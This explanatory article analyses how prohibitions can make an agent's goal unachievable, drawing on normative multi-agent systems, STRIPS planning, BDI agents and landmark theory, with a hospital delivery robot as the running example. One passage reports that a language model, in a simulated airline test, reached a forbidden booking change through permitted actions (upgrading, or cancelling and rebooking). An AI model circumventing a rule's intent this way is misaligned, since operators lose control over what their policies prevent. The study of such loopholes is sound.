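# How a prohibition can make an agent's goal unachievable: direct and indirect conflicts between norms and goals

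## Norms, goals and plans in artificial agents

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. People who build or host such agents usually also give them rules, and sometimes an agent cannot both keep a rule and reach its goal. Geofencing on drones can create this conflict. Fortune (2015) described how DJI drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and, by default, would neither take off inside a zone nor enter one. Some pilots could lift the restriction through an app, though not in every zone. General Aviation News' *What is geofencing and why does it matter to you?* (2019) pointed out that this could be a real obstacle for search-and-rescue crews, because the drone stays on the ground while the crew waits for an unlock. The rule alone can keep a drone with a full battery and a clear path from reaching the search area.

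Most research on conflicts between norms and goals comes from the study of normative multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment, whether they cooperate or compete. A normative multi-agent system adds norms, which are explicit rules about what the agents must, may or must not do or bring about. The definition in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) also requires that the agents can decide whether to follow the norms and that the system specifies how far the agents can change them.

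A designer who writes every agent in a system hardly needs norms, because the designer can code the desired behaviour directly. Norms become useful in open systems. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) explains that different people design the agents in such systems independently, and that each agent serves its own interests. In an online marketplace, the usual example, the operator has no access to the decision-making of a seller's software, which may be malicious or incompetent and may leave at any time. According to *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), regulating agents is worthwhile under these conditions. The operator cannot make a seller ship the goods, but it can publish a rule about shipping and act against sellers who break it.

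Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fit easily into this tradition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the field's definition assumes agents with a designed cognitive mechanism, whereas researchers may not know what mechanisms a language model uses. However, Boella and colleagues stated that their 2006 definition assumes nothing about an agent's internal workings. The objection therefore applies better to the agents the field has usually built than to the definition itself.

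### States, actions and plans

To say exactly when a rule blocks a goal, we need a model of what the agent can do. Much of the literature takes this model from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes designed it for a robot that moves around rooms and pushes boxes (*STRIPS*, 1970).

A state is the set of facts that are true of the world at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are a list of facts that the action makes true and a list of facts that it may make false. For the robot to push a box from x to y, both the robot and the box must be at x. When the robot goes from a to b, the planner deletes "robot at a" from the state and adds "robot at b". Any fact on neither list stays as it was. An earlier system lacked this convention, so it needed special axioms for everything that an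 action left unchanged, and after each move it might have to prove that a box the robot had never touched was still in its place.

In simplified set notation, with pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for an action's preconditions and its two lists, the agent can carry out action a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A goal is a condition the agent is trying to make true, such as "a box is at place b". A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from its present state and that achieves the goal.

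STRIPS in this form does not represent time, but many norms depend on it. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) therefore gave each action a duration. An action's preconditions must hold until it ends, and its effects occur only then. Their running example is a program that plans for an emergency team after an earthquake. Building a shelter takes four units of time and requires a secured, evacuated area where nobody has detected shocks. When the action ends, the shelter is built and the area no longer counts as evacuated. In their model, a plan achieves a goal if all the goal's requirements hold together in at least one state the plan passes through, even if a later action undoes them.

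### BDI agents

A STRIPS planner composes a plan from single actions, but many agents in research on norms choose among plans that a programmer wrote beforehand. These agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning. The three terms name parts of a program. In *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995), beliefs hold the system's information about its environment, desires its objectives, and intentions its currently chosen course of action.

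In each round of its loop, the agent reads new events, generates options, adds the ones it selects to its intentions and executes a step. It then drops the desires it has fulfilled and those that have become impossible. In Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, one agent worked out the landing order. It kept to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it start again. Intentions are meant to give the agent this persistence, because reconsidering everything at every step takes too much time.

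The stored plans form the agent's plan library. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes each plan as having a trigger, a context condition and a body. The trigger determines when the plan is relevant, the context condition lists what the agent must believe for the plan to be appropriate, and the body contains the actions and subgoals. Some BDI languages also attach deadlines to goals. In AgentSpeak(RT), for instance, an agent that cannot achieve all its goals in time pursues a set of achievable ones chosen by priority.

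If no plan in the agent's library applies, the agent may still be able to reach the goal through a sequence of actions that no programmer wrote down. *Planning in BDI agents* describes agents that use a planner to construct such a sequence.

### What a norm contains

Norms come in three types. An obligation requires something, a prohibition forbids something, and a permission allows something without requiring it. The names come from deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory and permitted. Shams and colleagues assume that the agent may do whatever no norm prohibits, so they don't need separate permissions. Norms can conflict with one another, most simply when one requires what another forbids, but a single prohibition can be enough to make a goal unachievable.

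Researchers disagree about what else belongs in a norm. Santos and colleagues found no common format in the literature, but some parts recur: the type of norm, the behaviour it regulates and the agent or role it addresses. Many proposals also include conditions that activate or deactivate the norm and a sanction, the penalty for breaking it. A date, an event or the execution of an action can activate a norm. Until recently, people also had to translate every norm by hand from ordinary language into logic. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for trying language models instead.

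Shams and colleagues represent a norm as five items: its type, the action that activates it, the action it targets, a deadline and a penalty. One of their prohibitions forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5 for violations. If detection starts at time 3 and takes one unit, the prohibition runs from time 4 to time 7, and an agent that waits until 7 to start building complies.

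Shams and colleagues allow two readings of a prohibition on an action during a set period. On the first, an agent violates the prohibition by starting the action within the period. On the second, the agent violates it only by both starting and finishing the action within the period. Building a shelter takes four units of time and the period lasts three, so no agent could violate this norm on the second reading. They apply the first reading to the shelter and keep the second for actions such as blocking a road, where the effect that matters comes only at the end.

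A prohibition can target an action or a state. Shams and colleagues use only norms that target actions. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) uses the notation F_y z for both kinds, where z is the task or state that must not occur and y is the task during which the prohibition applies. If only one action leads to a state, and always leads there, forbidding the action has nearly the same effect as forbidding the state. If several actions lead to the same state, forbidding one of them still allows the agent to reach that state through the others.

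In a test of customer-service agents for a simulated airline, the policy did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the test's designers expected the agent to refuse when a customer asked for one. The AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, sometimes got the customer onto a different flight anyway. The policy let any passenger change cabin and let passengers in the higher cabins change flights, so the model upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. In other runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The policy forbade the action of modifying a basic economy ticket, but the model could still achieve the same result through other actions. When the testers reworded the policy to rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped doing this.

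### Hard and soft norms

A hard norm, also called a regimented norm, is one that the system makes impossible to break. The system can do this only where it controls the means of breaking the norm. An agent can break a soft norm, usually called an enforced norm, but faces a sanction for doing so. Noriega and colleagues credit the underlying distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot and illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can ensure that an account never goes below zero, but it can't stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains.

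Researchers disagree about whether a hard norm is a norm at all. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint no agent can violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm. Boella and colleagues treat norms as soft constraints because some agents will break them, so the system has to monitor behaviour and apply sanctions. Shams and colleagues count both hard and soft constraints as norms, and note that hard norms guarantee compliance but greatly restrict the agent's autonomy.

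In planning, a hard prohibition on an action removes that action from the agent's options, and a hard prohibition on a state removes every step into that state. A soft prohibition keeps these options available but adds a penalty for taking them.

The same rule can change from one kind to the other. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its flight apps in the United States would show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots now get an alert and decide whether to fly. The law still requires them to obtain authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the drone no longer enforces this. DJI argued that detection and enforcement had become much easier, partly through Remote ID, a technology that helps authorities identify drones in flight. Soft norms depend on such detection, because sanctions cannot deter an agent that nobody can catch.

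### A hospital robot with two routes

For example, a robot must carry medicine from a hospital pharmacy, P, to a ward, W. It starts at P with the medicine on board and drives to a corridor, K. From there it can continue by a lift, L, or a ramp, R. Each move requires the robot to be at that move's starting point and puts it at the end point.

| Move | Minutes |
|---|---|
| P to K | 1 |
| K to L | 1 |
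| L to W | 1 |
| K to R | 2 |
| R to W | 3 |

The goal is "the medicine is at W". Leaving aside pauses and detours, exactly two plans achieve it. The lift route, P–K–L–W, takes 3 minutes, and the ramp route, P–K–R–W, takes 6. Both pass through the corridor. With no norm in force, the robot can use either route and would normally take the lift. If the goal also requires the medicine to arrive within four minutes, only the lift route achieves it.

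### Costlier, unachievable, or never achievable

Three different situations may lead people to say that a rule stopped an agent from reaching its goal. We can tell them apart by checking which of all the plans for the goal are compliant, meaning that they break no norm in force at any step.

Sometimes a norm rules out the quickest or cheapest plan but leaves a slower or more expensive one that still achieves the goal. A rescue crew can still fly if it gets its zone unlocked, but it loses time. The airline customer has to pay for an upgrade, a cost that appears in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, as quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*.

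A norm and a goal are incompatible if there are plans that achieve the goal but none of them complies with the norm. For example, a crew may have to search an area inside a zone that nobody can unlock. An obedient agent cannot achieve such a goal, but a disobedient one can if the norm is soft. Some agents therefore give up the goal, while others weigh it against the sanction for violating the norm.

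Sometimes no plan would achieve the goal, even if there were no norms. A drone with a dead battery cannot search any area, restricted or not, and the hospital robot cannot deliver the medicine within two minutes because its fastest route takes three.

If a hard norm is implemented by deleting the forbidden actions from an agent's system, the agent finds no plan for a goal that is incompatible with the norm, just as it finds none for a goal that is impossible anyway. Restoring the deleted actions and searching again can distinguish the two cases. If a plan now appears, the norm was the obstacle. With a BDI agent, an empty result from the plan library shows neither that the goal is impossible nor that it is incompatible with the norm, since a plan may exist that nobody has written down.

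## Prohibitions that forbid the goal itself

The simplest way for a prohibition to make a goal unachievable is to forbid the goal. Suppose the hospital adds a norm forbidding medicine in ward W, while the robot's goal is still "the medicine is at W". The lift route and the ramp route both comply until their last step, which breaks the norm. Any other route would break it too, because achieving the goal means putting medicine in the ward.

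Let g be the goal and p the forbidden condition, and let S_g and S_p be the sets of states in which each is true. The goal and the prohibition are directly incompatible if the goal has at least one plan and

S_g ⊆ S_p,

so that every state satisfying g also satisfies p. A plan achieves g only by passing through some state in S_g. That state also belongs to S_p, so the plan breaks the norm there. Nothing in this argument depends on which actions the agent has. More routes or a better planner cannot give the robot a compliant plan, whereas a single new action may be enough if the norm only forbids something the agent needs on the way to its goal.

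If the goal and the forbidden condition are both lists of facts that can be true or false independently, the two are directly incompatible if every fact on the forbidden list is also on the goal's list. For example, a norm against medicine at W rules out the goal of having the medicine at W and the robot back at the pharmacy, even though the goal contains an extra fact. Adding requirements to the goal never removes the conflict, but adding conditions to the norm can. If the hospital forbids medicine in the ward only while no nurse is there, the robot can deliver when a nurse is present.

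The quick test can miss conflicts when one fact implies another. Medicine at bed 3 is also in ward W, so a goal of delivering to bed 3 is directly incompatible with the norm even though the two lists share no entries.

### When the norm only narrows the goal

Now suppose that medicine is allowed in the ward but not at bed 3. Some of the states that satisfy "the medicine is at W" are forbidden and others are not, so the overlap is partial. The robot can replace g with the narrower goal "g and not p" and take the medicine to another bed. But if a doctor ordered the medicine for the patient in bed 3, the real goal was always to get it to that bed, and the incompatibility is direct. The same norm can therefore narrow a goal or rule it out, depending on how precisely the goal is stated.

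In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe a flood response in which a prohibition partly overlaps with an agent's goal. The agent must close off area 1, move the people there to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. The plan's conditions allow six combinations of where the people go and where the emergency services come from. Closing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and a norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, so the three combinations that send people to area 2 break the norm. The other three send them to area 3 or 4 and comply. The agent can still empty area 1, but it has fewer places to send people. A second norm requires the emergency services to come from nearby, and only one of the six combinations satisfies both norms.

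### Forbidding the last action but not the result

A norm may forbid the action that completes a goal but allow the resulting state. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from driving into the ward but allows medicine there. Only two of the robot's moves end at W, and the ban covers both, so the robot has no compliant plan. The incompatibility is indirect because the goal state itself is allowed. A nurse could carry the medicine in from the lift, which would achieve the goal without anyone breaking the norm. If the hospital instead banned the medicine from the ward, achieving the goal would break the norm even if the nurse carried it in.

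Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from drug law. They say that no legislation forbids being under the influence of opiates, but that a person breaks the law by using heroin to reach that state, and not by using prescribed morphine.

In *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions* (2015), Shams, De Vos and colleagues define a prohibition as conflicting with a goal if the forbidden action would bring about at least one fact that the goal requires, even if the agent could bring about that fact another way. They therefore rejected any plan that both achieved such a goal and complied with such a prohibition. This is correct if the forbidden action is the only way to bring about the fact and the ban never ends. Otherwise it excludes plans that would work, such as using a different action or waiting until the ban expires. In their 2017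 model, Shams and colleagues no longer fixed the conflicts in advance, and instead had the planner generate plans and check which goals and norms each one satisfied.

### How these conflicts arise

An agent can be given a goal and then forbidden to achieve it, because goals and norms often come from different authorities. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presented N-2APL, a programming language for agents that take norms into account. In this model, an organisation outside the agents sends them prohibitions while the system is running. The state of the environment, not the agent's goals, triggers a prohibition, so the organisation may forbid exactly what an agent is already trying to achieve. An agent may also receive norms from more than one organisation.

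Timing can cause a conflict even when one authority sets both the goal and the norm. A norm may become active only after the agent adopts its goal, for instance because the weather changes. In the flood example, the agent's first step activates the prohibition on area 2. Checking only the norms in force at the start would have missed this conflict, so Meneguzzi and colleagues simulate each option step by step before the agent chooses one.

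Sometimes a norm is too broad. Alves, Hübner and Marchi (2023), in *Exploring the Generality of Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe three agents on a grid of nine locations that must reach their destinations without colliding. If a norm stops only one agent from moving to occupied locations, the other two can still cause collisions. If it applies to all three, they avoid collisions and can still reach their destinations. A norm that forbids all movement also prevents collisions, but the agents never leave their starting points. Formally, the second norm differs from the third only by including the condition that another agent is at the target location. The ban on all movement forbids actions rather than destinations, but the agents can't reach their destinations without moving.

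Meneguzzi and colleagues observe that without a more flexible notation, designers must write either a blanket norm, which may be too broad, or a separate norm for every case. They let designers attach numerical limits to a norm, so that a single prohibition can forbid movement into a range of areas and leave the rest open. A prohibition that would have forbidden the whole goal can then forbid only part of it.

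### Prohibitions that expire

If a prohibition has an expiry date, the agent may only have to wait. Suppose the prohibition is already in force and ends at time e, and the agent must achieve the goal by time D. Since the two are directly incompatible while the prohibition lasts, a compliant plan has to achieve the goal at some time t such that

e ≤ t ≤ D.

If D comes before e, there is no such time and the goal is unachievable without a violation.

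Suppose the ban on medicine in the ward ends at minute 5. If the hospital robot takes the lift at once, it arrives at minute 3 and breaks the norm. If it takes the ramp, normally the worse route, it arrives at minute 6 and complies. It can do better by waiting two minutes and then taking the lift, arriving at minute 5. If the medicine has to arrive within four minutes, the robot cannot deliver it in time without breaking the norm.

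In the earthquake scenario of Shams and colleagues, detecting shocks triggers a ban on building a shelter, but the agent can still achieve both its goals because the ban expires after three time units. The goals are running a hospital, worth 25 points, and organising a survivors' camp, which is worth 18 and needs the shelter. Their program found three plans. One achieves only the hospital goal and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but breaks the ban twice, losing 5 points each time, and scores 33. The best achieves both goals without a violation and scores 43. Before building, the agent must evacuate the area, which takes five time units, and secure it, which takes three, so a ban triggered before the evacuation has expired by the time building starts. However, each new detection starts a new ban, so further detections could keep postponing the shelter.

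Many prohibitions end when an event occurs instead of at a fixed time, so the agent may not know whether they will end before its deadline. The event may even depend on the forbidden action. In the flood plan, area 2 becomes safe again when the emergency services reach area 1, which they can do only after the evacuation. If area 2 were the only possible destination, the agent would wait forever.

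### The evacuation scenario

Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, in *NBDI* (Norm-Belief-Desire-Intention, 2011), extended the BDI architecture so that agents could decide which norms to follow. In their example, a rescue agent wants to evacuate aid workers stranded in a dangerous place. A commander agent controls the troops and helicopters and issues three norms. The rescue agent receives additional resources for obeying some of them and must give some resources back if it breaks any of them.

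The agent scores each norm by how obeying or breaking it would affect its desires. In the example, every effect counts as one point.

| Norm | Active when | Score for obeying | Score for breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evacuate the workers | The workers are in danger | +3 | −1 |
| 2. Do not evacuate the workers | The weather is bad | −1 | −2 |
| 3. Do not use helicopters | The weather is bad | +1 | −1 |

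Norm 2 is directly incompatible with the agent's goal. Obeying it scores −1 because the agent would have to leave the workers where they are, and breaking it scores −2 because of the punishments. Norm 1 requires what the agent already wants and offers two rewards, so obeying it scores +3.

The agent first considers each norm separately. Obeying scores higher than breaking in all three cases, so when the weather is bad the agent intends both to evacuate the workers and not to evacuate them. It then looks for pairs of norms that require and forbid the same state, and compares the scores for the two ways of resolving the conflict. Obeying Norm 1 and breaking Norm 2 scores 3 − 2 = 1, while obeying Norm 2 and breaking Norm 1 scores −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent decides to break Norm 2.

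The norms that the agent has decided to obey then change the priorities of its desires. An obligation adds one point to a matching desire, and a prohibition subtracts one. Norm 2 is no longer among these norms, so the desire to evacuate gains a point from Norm 1 and becomes an intention. The agent still obeys Norm 3, which lowers the priority of plans that use helicopters, so it chooses a plan without them. It can satisfy Norm 3 by changing its plan, but any plan for the evacuation would violate Norm 2.

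Without Norm 1, the agent would decide to obey Norm 2 on the same scores, and its desire to evacuate would lose a point. But the architecture keeps the desire, and the agent pursues whichever desire has the highest priority. If evacuation still ranked first, or were its only desire, the agent would evacuate the workers and break a norm it had decided to obey. Lowering a desire's priority therefore ensures compliance only if another desire then ranks higher. Neto and colleagues chose to adjust priorities rather than suppress plans outright because suppression can block desires that matter greatly to the agent. They demonstrated the architecture only on this scenario, with equal weights for every effect, so the example explains the method but provides little evidence that it leads to good decisions elsewhere.

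### What the agent can do instead of replanning

Replanning helps if a compliant plan exists and the agent has not found it yet. When a goal and a norm are directly incompatible, no such plan exists, so the agent has to drop, postpone or change the goal, break the norm, or get it changed.

Postponing works only if the prohibition ends before the goal's deadline. Alechina and colleagues define prohibitions with deadlines, but in N-2APL they consider only the simpler case in which a prohibition never expires, so postponing is not an option. Their agents compare the importance of the goal with that of avoiding the sanction, and either drop the goal or accept the sanction.

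To change its goal, an agent needs to know something about what the goal was for. The robot could leave the medicine at a desk outside the ward, which helps if a nurse can give it to the patient there, but not if the patient needs it in bed. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer argue that agents should reconsider their goals while they are still planning. An agent that waits until something goes wrong may already have carried out part of its plan, and that part may involve a norm violation it could have foreseen.

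Changing the norm is usually up to whoever issued it. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues automatically revise prohibitions with deadlines, using records of how a system has behaved. They do this because designers can hardly write norms that work in every situation. Since the revision needs data from past runs, it may come too late for the agent whose goal exposed the problem.

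An agent can break the norm only if the norm is soft. If the hospital physically prevents medicine from entering the ward and neither the ban nor the goal will change, the robot has to give up the delivery.

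## Prohibitions that forbid something the goal requires

Suppose the hospital allows medicine in ward W again but closes corridor K to the robot. Having the medicine at W breaks no rule, but the lift route and the ramp route both begin with the corridor, so the robot breaks the norm one minute after setting off on either route. The norm forbids a step the robot must take to achieve its goal, rather than the goal itself.

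As before, S_g and S_p are the sets of states in which the goal g and the forbidden condition p are true. The goal and the prohibition are indirectly incompatible if

1. the goal has at least one plan,
2. S_g ⊄ S_p, so that at least one goal state is not a forbidden state, and
3. every plan for the goal passes through a state in S_p while the prohibition is in force.

Conditions 1 and 3 define norm-goal incompatibility in general, and condition 2 excludes the direct kind. For condition 2, S_g includes goal states that the agent currently has no way to reach. Suppose the hospital forbids wheel marks on the ward floor, and the robot leaves marks wherever it goes. Every delivery it can make ends in a forbidden state. But a robot with cleaner wheels could make the delivery without leaving marks, so S_g includes a permitted state and the incompatibility is indirect.

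Condition 3 depends on what the agent can do, so an indirect incompatibility can appear or disappear without any change to the norm. If the hospital builds a passage from the pharmacy straight to the lift, the robot can deliver without entering K. If the hospital closes the ramp for repairs, a ban on using the lift, which previously only delayed the robot by three minutes, makes the delivery impossible. The same norm can also block one agent but not another, since a nurse who can climb an outside staircase doesn't need the corridor.

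### Required conditions and landmarks

A required condition is one that holds at some point in every plan for the goal. Researchers in automated planning call such conditions landmarks. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines them as single facts. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the same three researchers and extends it to any logical combination of facts. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) still uses this broader definition.

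Planners use landmarks to guide their search. In an example from Richter and Westphal, the task is to move a box between two cities connected only by plane. The box must therefore be at the airport at some point and later in the plane. Their planner, LAMA, estimates how far it is from the goal by counting the landmarks it still has to achieve.

A permanent prohibition on p makes an otherwise achievable goal impossible exactly when p is a landmark for that goal. For example, a norm that kept boxes out of the airport would make the delivery impossible, even though it mentions neither the destination nor the plane.

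Facts in the goal are landmarks too, because they are true at the end of every plan. Landmarks alone therefore can't distinguish direct from indirect incompatibility, so condition 2 is needed. Facts that are true at the start are also landmarks. If the hospital forbids the robot to be at P, where it starts, the robot has broken the norm before it moves, and no plan can undo that. A designer who doesn't want this result has to apply the norm only from the first state that the agent can influence.

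When no plan achieves the goal, every fact counts as a landmark by definition, because there is no plan from which it is missing. Hoffmann and colleagues point this out and conclude that the definition makes sense only for solvable tasks. Condition 1 deals with the same problem. Without it, a ban on entering the hospital garden would count as incompatible with delivering the medicine within two minutes, which the robot cannot do even without the ban.

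To test whether a fact that is false at the start is a landmark, we can remove every action that makes it true and look for a plan. If there is none, every plan that reaches the goal must make the fact true, so it is a landmark. Removing the move from P to K leaves the robot stuck in the pharmacy, so being at K is a landmark. Removing the move from K to L still leaves the ramp route, so being at L is not. This is the same calculation as turning the norm into a hard norm and planning again.

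Hoffmann and colleagues use a faster version of the test, in which no action ever makes a fact false. This can only make the goal easier to reach, so if the goal is still unreachable, the fact is certainly a landmark. But the faster version can overlook landmarks. Suppose the robot carries only one pass, the lift uses up one pass, and the ramp has two doors that each use up a pass. The robot has to take the lift, but the faster test misses this because the pass never runs out, so the ramp still seems to work.

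They also give an example of a place mistaken for a landmark. On their road map, a traveller can get from A to D either through E or by a longer road through B and C. Their program first proposes E as a landmark because the shortest route goes through it. It then removes the moves into E, finds the road through B and C, and drops E as a landmark. The lift is like E, since the best plan uses it but another plan does not. Anyone who looks only at the agent's current plan could conclude that a norm blocks the goal when it blocks only that plan.

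### Five cases for the hospital robot

The following cases differ only in the norms and the deadline. The robot starts at P at minute 0. Without norms, it needs 3 minutes by lift or 6 by ramp.

| Norms and deadline | Lift route | Ramp route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never be at K | Breaks the norm | Breaks the norm | No compliant plan |
| Never be at L | Breaks the norm | Complies | Delivery takes 6 minutes instead of 3 |
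| Never be at L; never be at R | Breaks the norm on L | Breaks the norm on R | No compliant plan |
| Never be at L; deliver within 5 minutes | Breaks the norm | Too late | No compliant plan |
| Do not be at L before minute 4; deliver within 5 minutes | Complies if the robot waits 2 minutes | Too late | Delivery at exactly minute 5 |

The bans on K and L have the same form, and only the map shows that the ban on K makes the goal unachievable while the ban on L merely delays it. In the third and fourth cases, the ban on L blocks the goal only in combination with another norm or a deadline.

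### Norms that block a goal only together

Suppose the fire safety officer bans the robot from the lift and the building manager bans it from the ramp. Either ban alone would leave the robot one route for delivering the medicine, but together they make the delivery impossible.

Neither "the robot is at L" nor "the robot is at R" is a landmark, but "the robot is at L or at R" is. Richter and Westphal call this a disjunctive landmark. When they add a second plane to their example, the box no longer has to be in plane 1 or in plane 2 specifically, but it still has to be in one of them. The same idea covers any number of permanent prohibitions. A plan complies with prohibitions on p₁, p₂, …, pₙ only if none of these conditions is ever true, so a goal that has a plan is incompatible with the whole set exactly when

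p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ … ∨ pₙ

is a landmark, where ∨ means "or".

Checking norms one at a time can therefore miss an incompatibility. A single check with all the norms in force shows whether the goal is blocked. Finding out which norms are responsible is harder, because n norms have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models translate between a user and a planner, so that the user can ask why a set of goals is impossible. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both take up the evening. In the paper's terms, dinner and the match form a minimal unsolvable subset, which is a set of goals that no plan achieves together, although some plan achieves any smaller selection from it. A minimal correction set is a set of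 goals that the user can give up to make the rest achievable, with no goal given up unnecessarily. Here, dinner alone is one such set and the match alone is another.

Their system treats a prohibition as one more goal. It translates "never bring kids shopping" into the goal that the children are at no time at the store. In the same way, the robot can have three goals: deliver the medicine, never be at L, and never be at R. These form a minimal unsolvable subset, and dropping any one of them solves the problem. If the hospital also bans the robot from K, delivering the medicine and never being at K form a second such subset. There are then three minimal correction sets:

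- give up the delivery;
- lift the bans on K and L;
- lift the bans on K and R.

The ban on K is enough to block the delivery, but lifting only that ban no longer helps, because the other bans would still block it. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of norms. The calculation also treats the delivery and the bans alike, so someone still has to decide which of them matters least and who has the authority to waive it.

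*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) suggests a way to explain what went wrong, which a list of norms does not do by itself. When users ask why a planner did not do something else, their question adds constraints that can make the task unsolvable. The paper proposes relaxing these constraints until a plan exists again, then identifying which milestone they had made unreachable. For the robot, the explanation would be that the bans on L and R prevent it from getting beyond the corridor.

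### Deadlines and temporary bans

A deadline rules out slower plans, so it can turn an optional condition into a required one. Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017), in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*, use the example of a truck that must deliver a crate by one of two routes, which take 20 and 30 time units of driving. Either route meets a deadline of 40 units, but only the shorter one meets a deadline of 25. Every plan must then include the stop halfway along that route, which makes the stop a landmark. The planner calculates that the crate cannot arrive before 22, so no plan can meet a deadline of 20.

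The five-minute deadline has the same effect on the lift. Without the deadline, the robot could obey the ban on L by taking the ramp. The deadline makes the ramp too slow, so L is required and the ban blocks the goal. The deadline alone would also be harmless, since the robot could take the lift. If a doctor sets the deadline and a fire safety officer sets the ban, they might not realise that together they have made the delivery impossible.

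Marzal and colleagues also calculate the earliest and latest times at which a landmark can become true. In the truck's case, unloading takes 2 units, so a deadline of 25 means that the truck must arrive by 23. The second half of the drive takes 10 units, so the truck must reach the halfway stop by 13. We can do the same for the robot. It cannot reach the lift before minute 2, and it must reach it by minute 4 because the ride takes one minute. If t is the time at which it reaches L, then

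2 ≤ t ≤ 4.

If the hospital bans the robot from L only before minute 4, one time in this range remains. The robot drives to the corridor, waits there for two minutes, reaches L at minute 4 and arrives at W at minute 5. This plan works only because the ban does not apply at minute 4. If it did, the robot would have to reach L later and would miss its deadline. Marzal and colleagues describe a constraint in the planning language PDDL3.0 that, like this ban, excludes its endpoint and covers a period from u₁ up to but not including u₂.

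A temporary ban can also block the goal without covering all the possible arrival times, because the robot stays in the lift for a minute. Suppose the ban lasts from minute 2.5 to minute 4.5. If the robot reaches the lift at minute 2, it is still there when the ban begins. If it waits until minute 4, the latest it can arrive, the ban is still in force for another half minute. Any arrival time in between also breaks the ban.

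Some bans end when something in the environment changes, and the agent may be able to cause the change. Suppose the robot may not enter the corridor while a "wet floor" sign is standing there. If the robot can push the sign away from the pharmacy door, it has a plan that breaks no norm at any step, so the norm and the goal are compatible under the definition, though the hospital would probably disagree. In its test cases, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) records separately whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists and whether the agent itself caused the norm to stop applying. The paper calls the latter norm avoidance and tries to reduce it.

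### What a plan can need

In the corridor example, the robot has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. A case in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* is similar, because the agent must either drive on the pavement or fail to reach its goal. A prohibition can also block a plan by forbidding an action or resource the plan needs, or a side effect the agent cannot avoid.

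*Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) returns to the earthquake scenario with new times. The goal of organising a survivors' camp requires a secured area and a shelter. Securing the area and building the shelter both require an evacuated area, which only the action "evacuate" can produce. Every plan for the camp therefore includes "evacuate", which makes it a required action. A permanent ban on evacuating would block the camp even though the goal doesn't mention evacuation. To apply the landmark test to an action, we can add a fact to the model recording that the agent has carried out the action. The action is required exactly when this fact is a landmark.

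Resources include vehicles, money and energy. If a box must travel by plane and there are two planes, it can still be delivered when one is banned, but not when both are. A norm may also limit how much of a resource the agent uses. Suppose the robot's battery starts at 60%, the lift route uses 5 percentage points and the ramp route uses 15. If the battery must never fall below 50%, the robot can take the lift but not the ramp. Adding a ban on the lift then makes the goal unachievable, although neither norm mentions the ramp. The ramp route violates the battery norm because of the total energy it uses, not because of any single move.

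In the earthquake scenario, securing the area also cuts off access to it. The camp doesn't need the area to be inaccessible, but no other action secures the area, so every plan for the camp would violate a norm requiring access. The incompatibility is indirect because a team that could secure the area while letting ambulances through would achieve the goal and comply with the norm. A better version of the same action may be enough to comply with a norm that forbids a side effect, whereas a norm that forbids an intermediate state usually requires the agent to find a different route to the goal.

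Side effects are also easy to miss. Hoffmann and colleagues look for landmarks by working backwards from the goal and identifying preconditions that the relevant actions share. This search would never find cutting off access, because it is not a precondition of anything in the plan. Testing the forbidden condition directly, by removing the actions that cause it, reveals the problem. A designer who wants to know whether a norm blocks a goal should therefore run this test instead of relying on a planner's list of landmarks.

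An obligation can also block a goal by forcing an effect that undoes the goal. In the earthquake scenario, an agent that detects contaminated water must stop the supply, but the hospital goal requires an uninterrupted water supply from time 5 to time 8.

### A definition based on effects and times

Shams and colleagues define a conflict between a prohibition and a goal without comparing all the plans. Their goals have a set of requirements that must all be true throughout a period from m₁ to m₂. Their prohibitions forbid the agent to start an action from time c₁ up to but not including c₂. If the action takes d time units, a compliant agent cannot finish it from c₁ + d up to c₂ + d. The prohibition and the goal conflict if

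- at least one effect of the forbidden action is among the goal's requirements, and
- [c₁ + d, c₂ + d) overlaps [m₁, m₂].

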